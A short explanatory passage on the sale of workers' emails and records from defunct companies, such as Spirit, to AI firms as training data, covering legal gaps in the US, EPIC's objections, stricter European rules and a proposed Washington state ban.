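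Workers elsewhere have fewer protections than Spirit's. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that no US federal law bans employers from selling workers' data, and argued that employers should need workers' express consent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, supported the flight attendants in court. Its *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* quotes a comment to WIRED in which EPIC's Mayu Tobin-Miyaji doubts that anonymising can fully solve the problem. European law is stricter. Constantin (2026) notes in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that a defunct company in Europe can't sell customer records it never had the right to sell.

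Washington state legislators have proposed a Worker Data Privacy Act that would ban the sale of workplace records, even anonymised ones, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026). Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complained that state law lets employers treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal". The proceeds typically go to senior creditors and investors, and rarely to the people who wrote the messages. When Spirit's data went to auction, its flight attendants were still waiting to be paid for vacation and sick leave.
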